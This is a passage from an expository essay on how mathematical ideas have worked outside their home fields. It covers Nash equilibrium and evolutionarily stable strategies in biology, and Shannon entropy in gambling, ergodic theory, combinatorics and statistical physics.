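An equivalence of this kind is not impressive in itself, because thousands of NP-complete problems are equivalent to one another and we learn little about the rest from most of them. The time-limited problem has a better claim to be fundamental because people were studying it for its own sake before anyone found these connections. It is still unclear whether the reformulation will help prove the stronger theorem. Goldberg and colleagues could remove the allowance for running time only for algorithms that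 are right on average. They also showed that no proof that works relative to every oracle can do what is needed in the worst case, which rules out many familiar techniques.

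## Nash equilibrium and evolutionarily stable strategies in biology

A proof settles whether Kolmogorov complexity works in other parts of mathematics. Nash equilibrium moved from the theory of rational players to animal behaviour, where people also have to check it against observation.

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A strategy can be *mixed*, meaning the player picks at random with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with equal probability. John Nash defined the concept in 1949, as a graduate student in mathematics, and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium.

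*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, John Harsanyi and colleagues, describes Nash's aim as a general theory of games whose players cannot form coalitions or make binding agreements. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had presented game theory as a method for economics in a 1944 book. They gave a good account of games between two players with exactly opposed interests, but otherwise mostly considered players who could form coalitions and make binding agreements. In his thesis, Nash treated an equilibrium as a prediction of how rational people would play. If everyone knows the prediction and it is not an equilibrium, somebody has a reason to play differently, and the prediction fails.

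### Evolutionary stability

Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and male mule deer do not attack an opponent that turns away. Biologists used to explain such restraint by saying that serious fights would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) looked instead for an advantage to the individual. They asked which ways of fighting would be *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once a population had adopted one, no rare mutant that fought differently could do better.

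Let E(A, B) be the average payoff to an animal that plays A against an opponent that plays B. A strategy I is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Suppose almost every animal plays I and a few mutants play J. Nearly all contests are then against I-players, so under the first condition the mutants do worse than everyone else. If the mutants do equally well against I-players, their numbers may grow by chance until they often meet one another. The second condition ensures that I-players do better against the mutants than the mutants do against one another.

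Either way, E(I, I) is at least as large as E(J, I), so a player whose opponent plays I cannot gain by switching from I. Every ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

Not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS, as one of Maynard Smith and Price's own results shows. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. "Mouse" never uses dangerous tactics and flees from them, while "Retaliator" uses them only when attacked. In a population of Retaliators no other strategy does better, so Retaliator is a Nash equilibrium. But a Mouse and a Retaliator never provoke each other, so each averages 29.0 points against either strategy. Since Mouse ties with Retaliator in both conditions of the formula, Retaliator is not an ESS, although Maynard Smith and Price said it was. The tie allows Mouse to spread by chance. Once more than 7% of the population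 are Mice, another of the five strategies, which occasionally attacks to see whether the opponent hits back, will replace Retaliator.

The *Hawk–Dove game* is a simpler version with only two strategies. Two animals compete for a prize that adds 2 to the winner's fitness, which is roughly its expected number of surviving offspring. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its fitness by 4. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the opponent attacks. Two Hawks are equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4, so they average −1. Two Doves each get the prize half the time, so they average 1.

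| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A population of only Hawks or only Doves is not stable. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1. If half the population are Hawks, neither type has an advantage, because a Hawk earns ½(−1) + ½(2) = 0.5 and a Dove earns ½(0) + ½(1) = 0.5. In general, when the loss from injury is greater than the value of the prize, the stable share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by that loss.

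Playing Hawk half the time is an ESS if it resists any mutant that plays Hawk with a different probability q. Such a mutant earns 0.5 against the rest of the population, as any strategy does, so by the second condition the half-and-half strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. The half-and-half strategy earns 1.5 − 2q against the mutant, and the mutant earns 1 − 2q² against itself. The difference is 2(q − ½)², which is positive unless q is ½.

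In a population of only Doves, each would earn 1, twice as much as at the equilibrium. So the game does not support the idea that animals behave for the good of the species.

### What changed in the move

Nash's payoffs measure how much a player wants an outcome, while Maynard Smith and Price's measure what a contest contributes to reproductive success. Animals inherit their strategies rather than choosing them, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that "natural selection replaces reason". Biologists thereby avoid the grain of truth problem, the difficulty of giving rational players beliefs that allow for opponents as clever as themselves.

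The equilibrium condition stayed the same, but the reason for expecting it to hold changed. People leave a state that is not an equilibrium because somebody sees an advantage in leaving, while a population leaves it because a mutant that happens to do better has more offspring.

### Transfer or rediscovery?

Biologists were reasoning about equilibria before they used game theory. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why most species produce about as many males as females. Hamilton (1967) outlines the argument, which starts by supposing that males are rarer. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if there are 20 males and 80 females, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female. Parents that tend to have sons therefore have more grandchildren, and genes for having sons spread until the advantage disappears at equal numbers.

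In 1961, Richard Lewontin explicitly applied game theory to evolution by treating a population as a player against a changing environment. Its best strategy was the one with the least bad worst case. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, call this analogy striking but note that it did not lead to a research programme. The environment can hardly be a player, because it gains nothing from a population's losses. Lewontin's failure shows that not every way of applying game theory to evolution worked.

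In a 1967 article on species in which brothers compete for mates, Hamilton looked for an "unbeatable" sex ratio and noted a resemblance to game theory. In August 1968, according to Harman's *Birth of the first ESS* (2011), Price sent *Nature* a long paper on antlers and fighting. He argued that individual stags gain by limiting their fights, and proposed testing a strategy by checking whether selection would act against animals that deviated from it. Maynard Smith refereed the paper and liked it, but it was far too long for the journal. Price tried to add computer simulations, got stuck and never published it. Maynard Smith took up the problem in Chicago in 1970, worked out the formal conditions, and later wrote it up with Price.

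Maynard Smith knew very little game theory. In the 1997 Web of Stories interview *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, he recalled reading the first chapter of a textbook "just to get the notation". Piel (2019), in *John Maynard Smith and the Fact(s) of Evolution*, found that he took from it the idea of a payoff matrix, a table like the one above. He first heard of Nash equilibrium in about 1975, when his student Peter Hammerstein asked why he never cited Nash. Grodwohl and Parker report that he replied, "Who is Nash?"

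Maynard Smith borrowed the notion of a game but rediscovered the equilibrium. Hammerstein and the game theorist Reinhard Selten, in their contribution to Kuhn and colleagues, describe the episode as an extremely successful "transfer" from social to natural science. That description is accurate for the notion of a game but only partly accurate for Nash's concept.

The rediscovery of Nash's equilibrium in biology is only modest evidence of insight, and observations of animals matter more. Whewell might have counted the rediscovery as evidence that Nash had found something real, since he was impressed by code-breakers arriving independently at the same key. But Nash and Maynard Smith both started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, in which it is natural to ask whether anyone gains by switching strategies. Maynard Smith had also read Hamilton's article, and told Hamilton in 1977 that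 it must have influenced him without his noticing.

Nash had come close to the biologists' idea. His thesis includes a second interpretation of equilibrium, "mass action", in which members of large populations play a game repeatedly. They need not understand the game or reason about it, but they learn from experience which options work best. If their average behaviour becomes stable, it is at an equilibrium. Nash left this part out of his early papers, and few people knew about it until much later. The application to animals was still unplanned, and Selten and Hammerstein say it came as a complete surprise to most game theorists. But Nash had understood from the beginning that his equilibrium did not require rational players, which makes its success in biology less mysterious.

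### Sons and daughters

Price had hoped to show that natural selection usually leads to peaceful contests. Later models and observations have challenged this, and Grodwohl and Parker note that some animals fight despite great harm to themselves. Equilibrium reasoning has had more success with sex ratios.

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton considered what happens if n mothers lay their eggs in one place, the offspring mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. A mother's sons then often compete with each other, so she wastes effort by having too many sons.

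Suppose that all the mothers lay equally many eggs, that every other mother has a share r of sons, and that one mother has a share x. Her success is proportional to

(1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r].

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the females her sons fertilise, which is the total number of daughters multiplied by her sons' share of all the males. At an equilibrium, she does best by having the same share of sons as everyone else. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero at x = r gives

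r = (n − 1)/(2n).

This is a Nash equilibrium, though Hamilton did not call it one.

Fig wasps are good for testing the formula because the mothers die in the fig where they lay their eggs, so researchers can count them afterwards. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) explains that inbreeding makes these mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, so the predicted share of sons has to be multiplied by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1). The table compares the original and corrected predictions with typical values from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

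| Mothers in the fig | Sons, simple formula | Sons, corrected formula | Sons, typical fig wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Many | 50% | 50% | About 50% |

The prediction of zero sons for a lone mother means that she should produce only enough sons to fertilise all her daughters. Greeff and Kjellberg found an average of 12% sons across 39 species.

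They think people have exaggerated the agreement, though it looks impressive. The theory is about what each mother does, but many studies report only averages, which can hide differences between mothers. Precise adjustment also matters less than one might expect. Compared with a lone mother who has 50% sons, one who has 10% sons does 80% better, and one who always has 3 sons in every 14 offspring still does 57% better. Most of the benefit comes from having far more daughters than sons, which a wasp can do without counting its rivals.

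Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, offer another explanation for the rising share of sons. They let mothers of five species lay eggs for one hour and then killed the mothers. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when mothers laid eggs for their whole lives. Fig wasps thus lay most of their sons first. When several mothers share a fig, each lays fewer eggs, so the share of sons rises even if no mother changes the order in which she lays sons and daughters.

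Selection could have produced this habit because it gives roughly the right ratios, so the experiment does not refute Hamilton. But the experiment makes the match across different numbers of mothers weaker evidence than it looks. The excess of daughters is better evidence, because Fisher's argument implies equal numbers of sons and daughters.

Researchers are still extending the theory. In some parasitic wasps, the sex ratio depends on whether the mothers sharing a host are sisters. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, worked out what mothers should do in this case, and their results match the observations. Because the observations prompted the calculation, this match is less impressive than a successful prediction would have been.

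### Lizards, butterflies and digger wasps

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats, and *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* summarises how they behave. Orange males defeat blue ones in disputes and hold large territories. Yellow males imitate females and sneak matings in those territories, which are too large for orange males to watch. Blue males guard their females closely, which keeps yellow males out. So orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange, as in rock-paper-scissors.

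Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively tracked the three colours from 1990 to 1995. As *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* recounts, they estimated the payoffs from field data, and their model predicted the oscillations in the colours' frequencies. According to Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith said "They have read my book!" when he heard the news.

Six years is a short time to establish a cycle. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* later extended the record to 2013, added three experimental populations, used new statistical methods and a broader measure of fitness, and confirmed the basic pattern. But the game doesn't fit every lizard with a coloured throat. The study of European wall lizards that summarises the side-blotched lizards' behaviour found no corresponding differences between the wall lizards' colour forms.

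One success surprised Maynard Smith himself. He had calculated that animals could settle contests by a simple convention, that the first to arrive keeps the territory, but he doubted that they did. When he said so at a seminar in Texas, Larry Gilbert, a young researcher, described an experiment on swallowtail butterflies. Males hold hilltops, and the owner always wins against an intruder. Gilbert had let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days. When he released both there on the same day, they fought for a long time, as one would expect if each considered itself the owner.

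The result is use-novel because Maynard Smith had not known of it, but Gilbert never published it. Geoff Parker, a biologist who worked with Maynard Smith on contests, accepts the proof that such a convention can be stable but thinks one is unlikely in nature.

Female digger wasps usually dig a burrow alone, but sometimes two use the same one. Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Alan Grafen first supposed that digging and joining were two strategies in equilibrium, in which case both should do equally well. Brockmann's field data showed that diggers did about twice as well as joiners, so they rejected the model. They then assumed that a wasp can't tell whether a burrow is already in use, so that sharing is an accident. The new model fitted a population in New Hampshire but not one in Michigan.

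The equilibrium condition was useful here because it ruled out a plausible hypothesis. The second model's success counts for less, since it was devised after the first had failed and fitted only one of the two populations. Hammerstein and Susan Riechert had similar results with spiders, whose behaviour fitted the theory in desert grassland but not beside a river. They suggested that spiders moving in from elsewhere kept the riverside population from adapting fully. Genetic evidence later gave this explanation independent support by showing that many genes were flowing into that population.

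### When genes get in the way

Game theorists in biology usually assume that offspring simply inherit their parents' strategies, but real inheritance can prevent a population from reaching an ESS. For example, if only animals with two different versions of a gene play the best strategy, half of their offspring together will have two copies of the same version and play something else. In the 1960s the population geneticist P. A. P. Moran found that when a trait depends on two genes, average fitness can even fall under natural selection, because reproduction keeps breaking up good combinations. Lewontin worked on the problem with a colleague and reported that the ESS "rarely" matched a stable state of the genetic system.

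Hammerstein and Selten replied with the *streetcar theory*. A population is like a streetcar that stops wherever the existing genes reach a balance. Passengers get on and off at each stop, as new mutations enter the population and old genes disappear, until a new mutation sets the car moving again. It reaches the terminal when no mutation can change how the animals behave. They proved that in a standard two-gene model the terminal must be a Nash equilibrium, and that a population in which all animals behave alike is at the terminal exactly when its strategy is an ESS.

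This gives biologists a reason to look for Nash equilibria even when they know nothing about the genes. But the theorem does not show how long a population takes to reach an equilibrium, or whether it ever does. Some games with more than two strategies have no ESS, even though Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The lizards' frequencies keep cycling instead of settling.

Some geneticists also thought the ESS unnecessary. Bryan Clarke told Parker that they already had a theory of *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. Eric Charnov's experience with sex ratios partly answers this objection. He used both approaches and found that the genetic one mainly confirmed the answers he already had, while the ESS approach was often easier to use. Maynard Smith admitted in a 1985 letter that his method was "a bit hand-waving", but pointed out that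 nobody would ever know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour.

### Back to economics

Maynard Smith and Price designed the ESS for animal contests. By 1979 Maynard Smith could list eight problems to which people had applied game theory, including how animals disperse and how plants divide their resources. Sigmund, in *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability*, says that the idea "soon grew far beyond its original purpose", so the ESS, too, was fruitful in ways its designers had not planned.

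Mathematicians then gave the theory a dynamic form. In 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed what people now call the *replicator equation*, in which each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below the average. In the Hawk–Dove game above, if h is the share of Hawks, the equation is

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

The share of Hawks rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. It also stays constant at h = 0, because there are no Hawks to reproduce, but introducing a single Hawk makes it rise. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund showed that the same equation describes models in population genetics, ecology, animal behaviour and the chemistry that came before life.

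Economists were slow to take an interest in biologists' work on game theory. Biologists met Selten and others at a conference in Bielefeld in 1978, but Grodwohl and Parker recall that some economists regarded the biologists' work as redundant. Grodwohl and Parker think its main effects on economics came well after the early 1980s, possibly because of Robert Axelrod and Hamilton's computer simulations of cooperation.

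The biologists' approach helped economists explain how people who do not reason perfectly could reach an equilibrium, a question that Nash's rational interpretation leaves open. Jörgen Weibull, an economist who contributed to Kuhn and colleagues, considered large populations whose members copy strategies that pay better than average. He showed that any stable state of such a population is a Nash equilibrium, which makes Nash's mass-action idea precise. But a population doesn't necessarily reach one. *In the light of evolution VIII* points out that convergence depends on the game and on how people learn, and that the results change when people mostly interact with others like themselves.

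Most work in evolutionary game theory today is about cooperation, in systems ranging from microbes and tumours to human societies. In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) observe that the replicator equation is still the field's most widely used after half a century, even though mathematicians have since developed alternatives. They argue that it has influenced what biologists expect to see partly because it came early, so its popularity is a poor measure of how much it has explained.

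## Shannon's entropy in gambling, physics and mathematics

Shannon's entropy has more uses outside its own field than Nash equilibrium or Kolmogorov complexity. It also became fashionable, so people tried it on many more problems, including some in psychology and biology where it failed. The number of successes therefore matters less than which of Shannon's results each one relied on.

### What Shannon built it for

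Suppose a source emits symbols at random, and the probabilities of the different symbols are p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy of the source is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gives the example of a source that emits A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Encoding A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes an average of exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter, compared with 2 for a code that gives every letter the same length.

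According to the source coding theorem, one can encode long messages in as close to H binary digits per symbol as one likes, but not in fewer. According to the channel coding theorem, one can send information over a noisy channel with as few errors as one likes at any rate below the channel's capacity, but not at any rate above it. If a channel carries 1,000 binary digits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong, its capacity is 919 bits per second. This is less than 990 because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong.

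Shannon was working on an engineering problem. New methods of modulating signals had made engineers want a general theory of communication, and he stated the problem as reproducing in one place a message selected in another. The meaning of the message was irrelevant to this problem. Shannon thought the theory might also help with computing machines and telephone exchanges, but did not mention gambling, the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time or the theory of finite sets.

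Shannon had little freedom in choosing the formula. He wanted a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes. It also had to give the same answer when a choice is broken into stages. For example, choosing between outcomes with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙ is the same as tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, choosing between outcomes with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. In bits, the uncertainties should satisfy 1.459 = 1 + ½ × 0.918. Only the entropy formula meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit. Shannon nevertheless called this theorem unnecessary to the theory and said that "the real justification" of the definitions lay in their implications.

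Shannon estimated that written English is about 50% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write, and he used redundancy to work out when large crossword puzzles are possible. If the redundancy is R, only about one in 26^(Rn) strings of n letters is acceptable. An n-by-n grid has 26^(n²) fillings and 2n lines that must all be acceptable, so about 26^(n²(1 − 2R)) fillings remain. Large puzzles are therefore just possible at a redundancy of 50%, and three-dimensional ones at 33%. The example is partly a joke, but it uses entropy to count things, which mathematicians later did seriously.

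### Kelly's gambler

The outside use closest to Shannon's own came from John Kelly, his colleague at Bell Labs. Shannon's rate of transmission had a clear meaning for people who encode messages, because of the channel coding theorem. Kelly explained in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) that many people wanted it to have a meaning even where nobody would encode anything. Some had already designed radar detectors to maximise it, simply assuming that this made sense.

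Kelly imagined a gambler who receives results over a noisy private wire before the bookmaker hears them. Suppose the wire names the winner of an even contest correctly 60% of the time, and the bookmaker pays even money. Staking everything on each tip gives the highest average winnings, but that average comes from a tiny chance of a huge fortune. After ten bets, the gambler is broke with a probability of more than 99%.

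Now suppose the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of the current capital each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the chance of winning is p, the capital grows in the long run like 2^(GN) over N bets, where

G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 2p − 1, so a gambler who wins with probability 0.6 should stake 20%. Substituting this back gives

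G = 1 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) = 1 − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. For p = 0.6 the entropy is about 0.971, so the capital grows by about 0.029 bits per bet and typically doubles every 34 bets. Someone who is greedier and stakes 40% has a growth rate slightly below zero and slowly goes broke, despite having the better of every bet.

The capacity of a wire that is right 60% of the time is also 1 − H(0.6). Kelly proved that at fair odds (odds that match the probabilities), the greatest possible growth rate always equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. He also extended the result to arbitrary odds.

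Kelly's result depends on the logarithm, which turns repeated multiplication into addition, and on the law of large numbers, which makes the average logarithm determine the long-run result. It uses neither coding theorem. Anyone who knew calculus could have found the 20%, and Daniel Bernoulli had proposed judging gambles by the average logarithm of wealth in 1738. Kelly added exactly how much a tip is worth in terms of the information in it. He was also looking for a situation that would give Shannon's quantity a meaning, so finding one is less impressive than if gamblers had come across the entropy formula by themselves.

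The economist Paul Samuelson objected for years to the advice people drew from this result. Fast long-run growth is only one thing a bettor might want, and somebody who dreads losses more than Bernoulli's logarithm implies should stake less than 20%. The objection is right, but it concerns what people should want and doesn't affect the theorem about growth rates.

### Telling two random systems apart

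The next use was in pure mathematics. Here, a *dynamical system* is a set of states, a probability for each region of the set, and a rule that moves every state forward one step without changing the probabilities. In the fair two-symbol shift, a state is a sequence of fair coin tosses that extends endlessly into the past and the future, and each step moves one place along the sequence. The fair three-symbol shift uses rolls of a fair three-sided die instead.

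Mathematicians count two systems as the same, or *isomorphic*, if a reversible translation between their states preserves probabilities and turns one step in the first system into one step in the second. In the 1950s nobody yet knew whether the two-symbol and three-symbol shifts were the same. The different numbers of symbols did not settle the question, because an endless random string of binary digits can be read as a number between 0 and 1 and rewritten in base 3, which gives a perfectly random string of ternary digits. That translation fails only because moving one place along the binary string doubles the number, while moving one place along the ternary string triples it. The standard tests, which came from the theory of linear operators, gave the same results for both shifts.

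In 1958 Kolmogorov, who knew Shannon's work well, brought entropy to the problem, and Yakov Sinai gave the definition its general form the next year. If we give each state one of finitely many labels and record the label at each step, the record has a certain entropy per step. The *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy* of the system is the highest value that any choice of labels gives, or the limit of those values if no choice reaches it. It is 1 bit for the two-symbol shift and log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits, for the three-symbol shift.

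Isomorphic systems must have the same entropy, so these two are different. In outline, the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose there were a translation. Each ternary symbol might then depend on the entire binary sequence, but the k binary symbols on either side would determine it with as small an error rate as one likes, provided k is large enough.
2. A run of n ternary symbols would then follow from about n + 2k binary ones, apart from a few errors.
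3. The ternary run has an entropy of 1.585n bits and the binary run has about n + 2k. The information needed to correct the errors is only a small fraction of a bit per symbol.
4. For large n this is impossible, because one cannot get 1.585n bits out of little more than n.

Shannon had already proved much of this. His 1948 paper proves that an encoder with finite memory cannot produce more entropy than it receives, and that the two amounts are equal if the encoding is reversible. It also gives the exact amount of information needed to correct errors. Kolmogorov and Sinai had to deal with encodings that have unlimited memory, but Shannon's idea and theorems carried over.

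In 1959, L. D. Meshalkin found evidence that entropy was more than a crude test that separates some systems and misses others. He showed that a shift on four equally likely symbols is isomorphic to one on five symbols with probabilities ½, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ and ⅛. Both have an entropy of 2 bits. His translation from the five-symbol shift treats the common symbol as a closing bracket and each of the other four as an opening bracket. The two types are equally frequent, so with probability 1 every bracket has a partner. Two bits are needed to specify which of the four symbols an opening bracket stands for. The translation leaves one of these bits in place and moves the other to the partner. Every position then has a bracket type and one extra bit, which makes four equally likely combinations. Matching the brackets again and returning the moved bits reverses the translation.

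In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that any two shifts with independent symbols and the same entropy are isomorphic, however different their probabilities. So for these systems, the number Shannon devised to measure telegraph traffic is enough to determine whether two are isomorphic. Ornstein also showed that entropy is not enough for every system, by constructing a thoroughly unpredictable one that has positive entropy but is not isomorphic to any shift with independent symbols.

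This is about as strong as such cases get. Mathematicians had asked the question before anyone connected it with entropy, their existing tools had failed to answer it, and Shannon's own theorems supplied the central step. The definition also turned out to be the right one for independent shifts, since Ornstein's theorem shows that no finer measure could distinguish them better.

### Counting with entropy

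Entropy is also useful in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, which does not involve messages and often involves no randomness. Samotij (2026), in *Entropy methods in combinatorics*, traces the connection to the fact that if one picks a member of a finite set at random, with all members equally likely, the entropy of the choice is the logarithm of the set's size. One can therefore count a set by estimating an entropy. This helps because entropies obey powerful inequalities that seem to have no direct counterpart for sizes.

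James Shearer proved one of these in 1978. In its simplest case, suppose there are some points in space and one looks at the shadows they cast on the floor and two adjacent walls. If each shadow consists of 100 points, how many points can there be? Pick one at random and call its coordinates X, Y and Z. Write H(Y | X) for the entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Then

- H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X);
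- H(Y, Z) ≥ H(Y | X) + H(Z | X, Y);
- H(X, Z) ≥ H(X) + H(Z | X, Y).

The two inequalities hold because conditioning on more variables never increases entropy. The right-hand sides add up to twice H(X, Y, Z), so the entropy of the point is at most half the sum of the shadows' entropies. Each shadow has an entropy of at most log 100, so there are at most 100^(3/2) = 1,000 points, and a 10 × 10 × 10 cube has exactly that many. Shearer's inequality covers any number of coordinates and any collection of shadows in which every coordinate appears often enough.

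The proof uses only two properties of entropy, the *chain rule* for splitting it into stages and the rule that knowledge never increases it. Both are in Shannon's 1948 paper, where they help to show that H is a reasonable measure of uncertainty. Lynn Loomis and Hassler Whitney had already proved a version of the result about shadows in 1949. As with many incompressibility proofs, the new method gives a short proof of an old theorem.

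Jaikumar Radhakrishnan used entropy to prove an inequality about matrices that L. M. Brègman had established in 1973, applying the chain rule to the coordinates in random order. Nathan Linial and Zur Luria then adapted this method to Steiner triple systems, which are collections of triples drawn from n points such that every pair of points lies in exactly one triple. They proved that there are at most about (n/e²)^(n²/6) of them, and Peter Keevash found a matching lower bound by other means.

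The best-known recent success concerns the union-closed sets conjecture, which Peter Frankl posed in 1979. A family of sets is *union-closed* if the union of any two of its members is also a member. Frankl conjectured that in every such finite family, other than the one containing only the empty set, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. Until 2022, nobody had proved this even with "half" replaced by "one percent".

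Justin Gilmer did so that year. His argument starts by picking two sets, A and B, independently and at random from the family. Their union is also in the family, so its entropy can't exceed that of A, which is the logarithm of the family's size. But suppose every element is rare, say in 10% of the sets. Then it is in the union 19% of the time, and an event with probability 0.19 has an entropy of 0.70 bits, against 0.47 for one with probability 0.1. The union should therefore have more entropy than A, which is a contradiction.

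The difficulty is that whether a set contains one element may depend on which others it contains. Gilmer used the chain rule to deal with the elements one at a time, which leaves an inequality about averages that takes some calculus to prove. His version gave a bound of 1%, and he predicted that a better inequality would give (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. This is the probability p at which an element's membership in one set is as uncertain as its membership in the union of two independently chosen sets, which has probability 2p − p². Four groups independently proved his prediction soon afterwards.

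Skill is a poor explanation for this success because Gilmer spent most of a year on the problem as a student in 2013 and got nowhere, according to Quanta Magazine's *Long Out of Math, an AI Programmer Cracks a Pure Math Problem* (2023). He left mathematics in 2015 and was working on machine learning at Google when he returned to the problem. The main change was the tool, though nine years of thinking about other things may have helped.

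The conjecture is still open. The best bound is 0.38288, which Costa and Sadhu (2026) proved in *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture* by combining two ways of choosing the pair of sets. They also showed that their inequality can't improve on this by more than a few billionths. Nearly four years of refinements have added less than 0.1 percentage points to the 38.2% bound. One reason is that Gilmer's argument also works for families that contain almost all of their unions. Zachary Chase and Shachar Lovett showed this, and proved that 38.2% is the best possible bound for those families. A proof of 50% will therefore have to use the fact that a union-closed family contains every union.

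Entropy has also been the main tool for studying Sidorenko's conjecture about networks of points and lines. The conjecture concerns patterns whose points fall into two groups, with lines only between the groups. It was that among large networks with a given density of lines, random ones contain about as few copies of any such pattern as possible. Samotij credits entropy arguments with most of the recent progress, which covered many special patterns, and still listed the conjecture as open in July 2026. By October an OpenAI model had found counterexamples, which appear in the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The theorems about special patterns still hold, but they had encouraged people to expect the conjecture to be true in general, and a formalism's success on the problems people choose for it can mislead in this way.

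### Marton's conjecture

Katalin Marton was an information theorist, but the conjecture named after her is about sets of bit strings, and its statement does not involve information. The strings all have the same length and are added place by place without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Let A be a set of such strings and A + A the set of all sums of two of them. If A is a *subgroup*, meaning that it contains the sum of any two of its members, then A + A is no larger than A. If the strings in A are unrelated, A + A is much larger than A.

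Marton conjectured that sets in between are close to subgroups. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A should cover A, and the number of copies needed should be at most a constant times a fixed power of K. The closest earlier result, proved by Tom Sanders in 2012, had a number of copies that grows somewhat faster than any power of K. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the conjecture in 2023 with at most 2K¹² copies, and volunteers checked the proof in the Lean proof language within weeks. In 2024 the same four extended the result to digits that add modulo any fixed number.

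They worked with random strings instead of sets. For independent random strings X and Y, define the distance

d(X, Y) = H(X + Y) − ½H(X) − ½H(Y).

The distance between X and Y is zero only when both are spread evenly over shifted copies of the same subgroup. If X and Y are both random members of A, the distance is at most log K. Gowers and his co-authors looked for a pair with the smallest possible distance that still resembled the original, and showed that adding strings together, or fixing the value of such a sum, can improve any pair with a positive distance. The chain rule divides the distance exactly into a part for each operation and a remainder that measures how much certain sums depend on one another. If neither operation helps, the remainder must be small, so the sums are nearly independent.

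The end of the proof uses three random strings U, V and W that always add up to zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that any two of them are exactly independent. Any two determine the third, so H(U) + H(V) = H(U, V) = H(U, W) = H(U) + H(W), and therefore H(V) = H(W). By the same reasoning, all three entropies are equal. So adding U to V creates no extra entropy, and the distance between U and V is zero, which gives a subgroup.

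Restricting a set to the members with a given sum produces pieces of different sizes, and estimates tend to lose a constant factor at every step. Entropy averages over the pieces and, because the chain rule is exact, loses nothing. Imre Ruzsa and Tao had both developed the analogy between sumsets and entropy more than a decade before the proof, and their attempts to use it also produced theorems.

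### Jaynes and the return to physics

Physics is the hardest case to judge because Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs had already used the formula in the theory of heat. Shannon remarked on the resemblance and took the name "entropy" from physics. A success in statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its molecules, is therefore less surprising than Ornstein's theorem was.

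In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a new reason for using the formula. If we know only the average energy of a system, many probability distributions over its states fit that average. Jaynes advised choosing the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would assume something we do not know. In that distribution, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Physicists had long relied on this distribution, and Gibbs had already shown that it has the greatest entropy for its average energy.

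Jaynes gave the distribution a new justification. Physicists had usually justified it by supposing that a system left alone eventually visits all its possible states in the right proportions, which is very hard to prove for a real gas. Jaynes treated the distribution as a result of reasoning under uncertainty, which needs no such assumption. He relied on Shannon's proof that only one formula meets the three requirements, a theorem Shannon had called unnecessary for his own theory.

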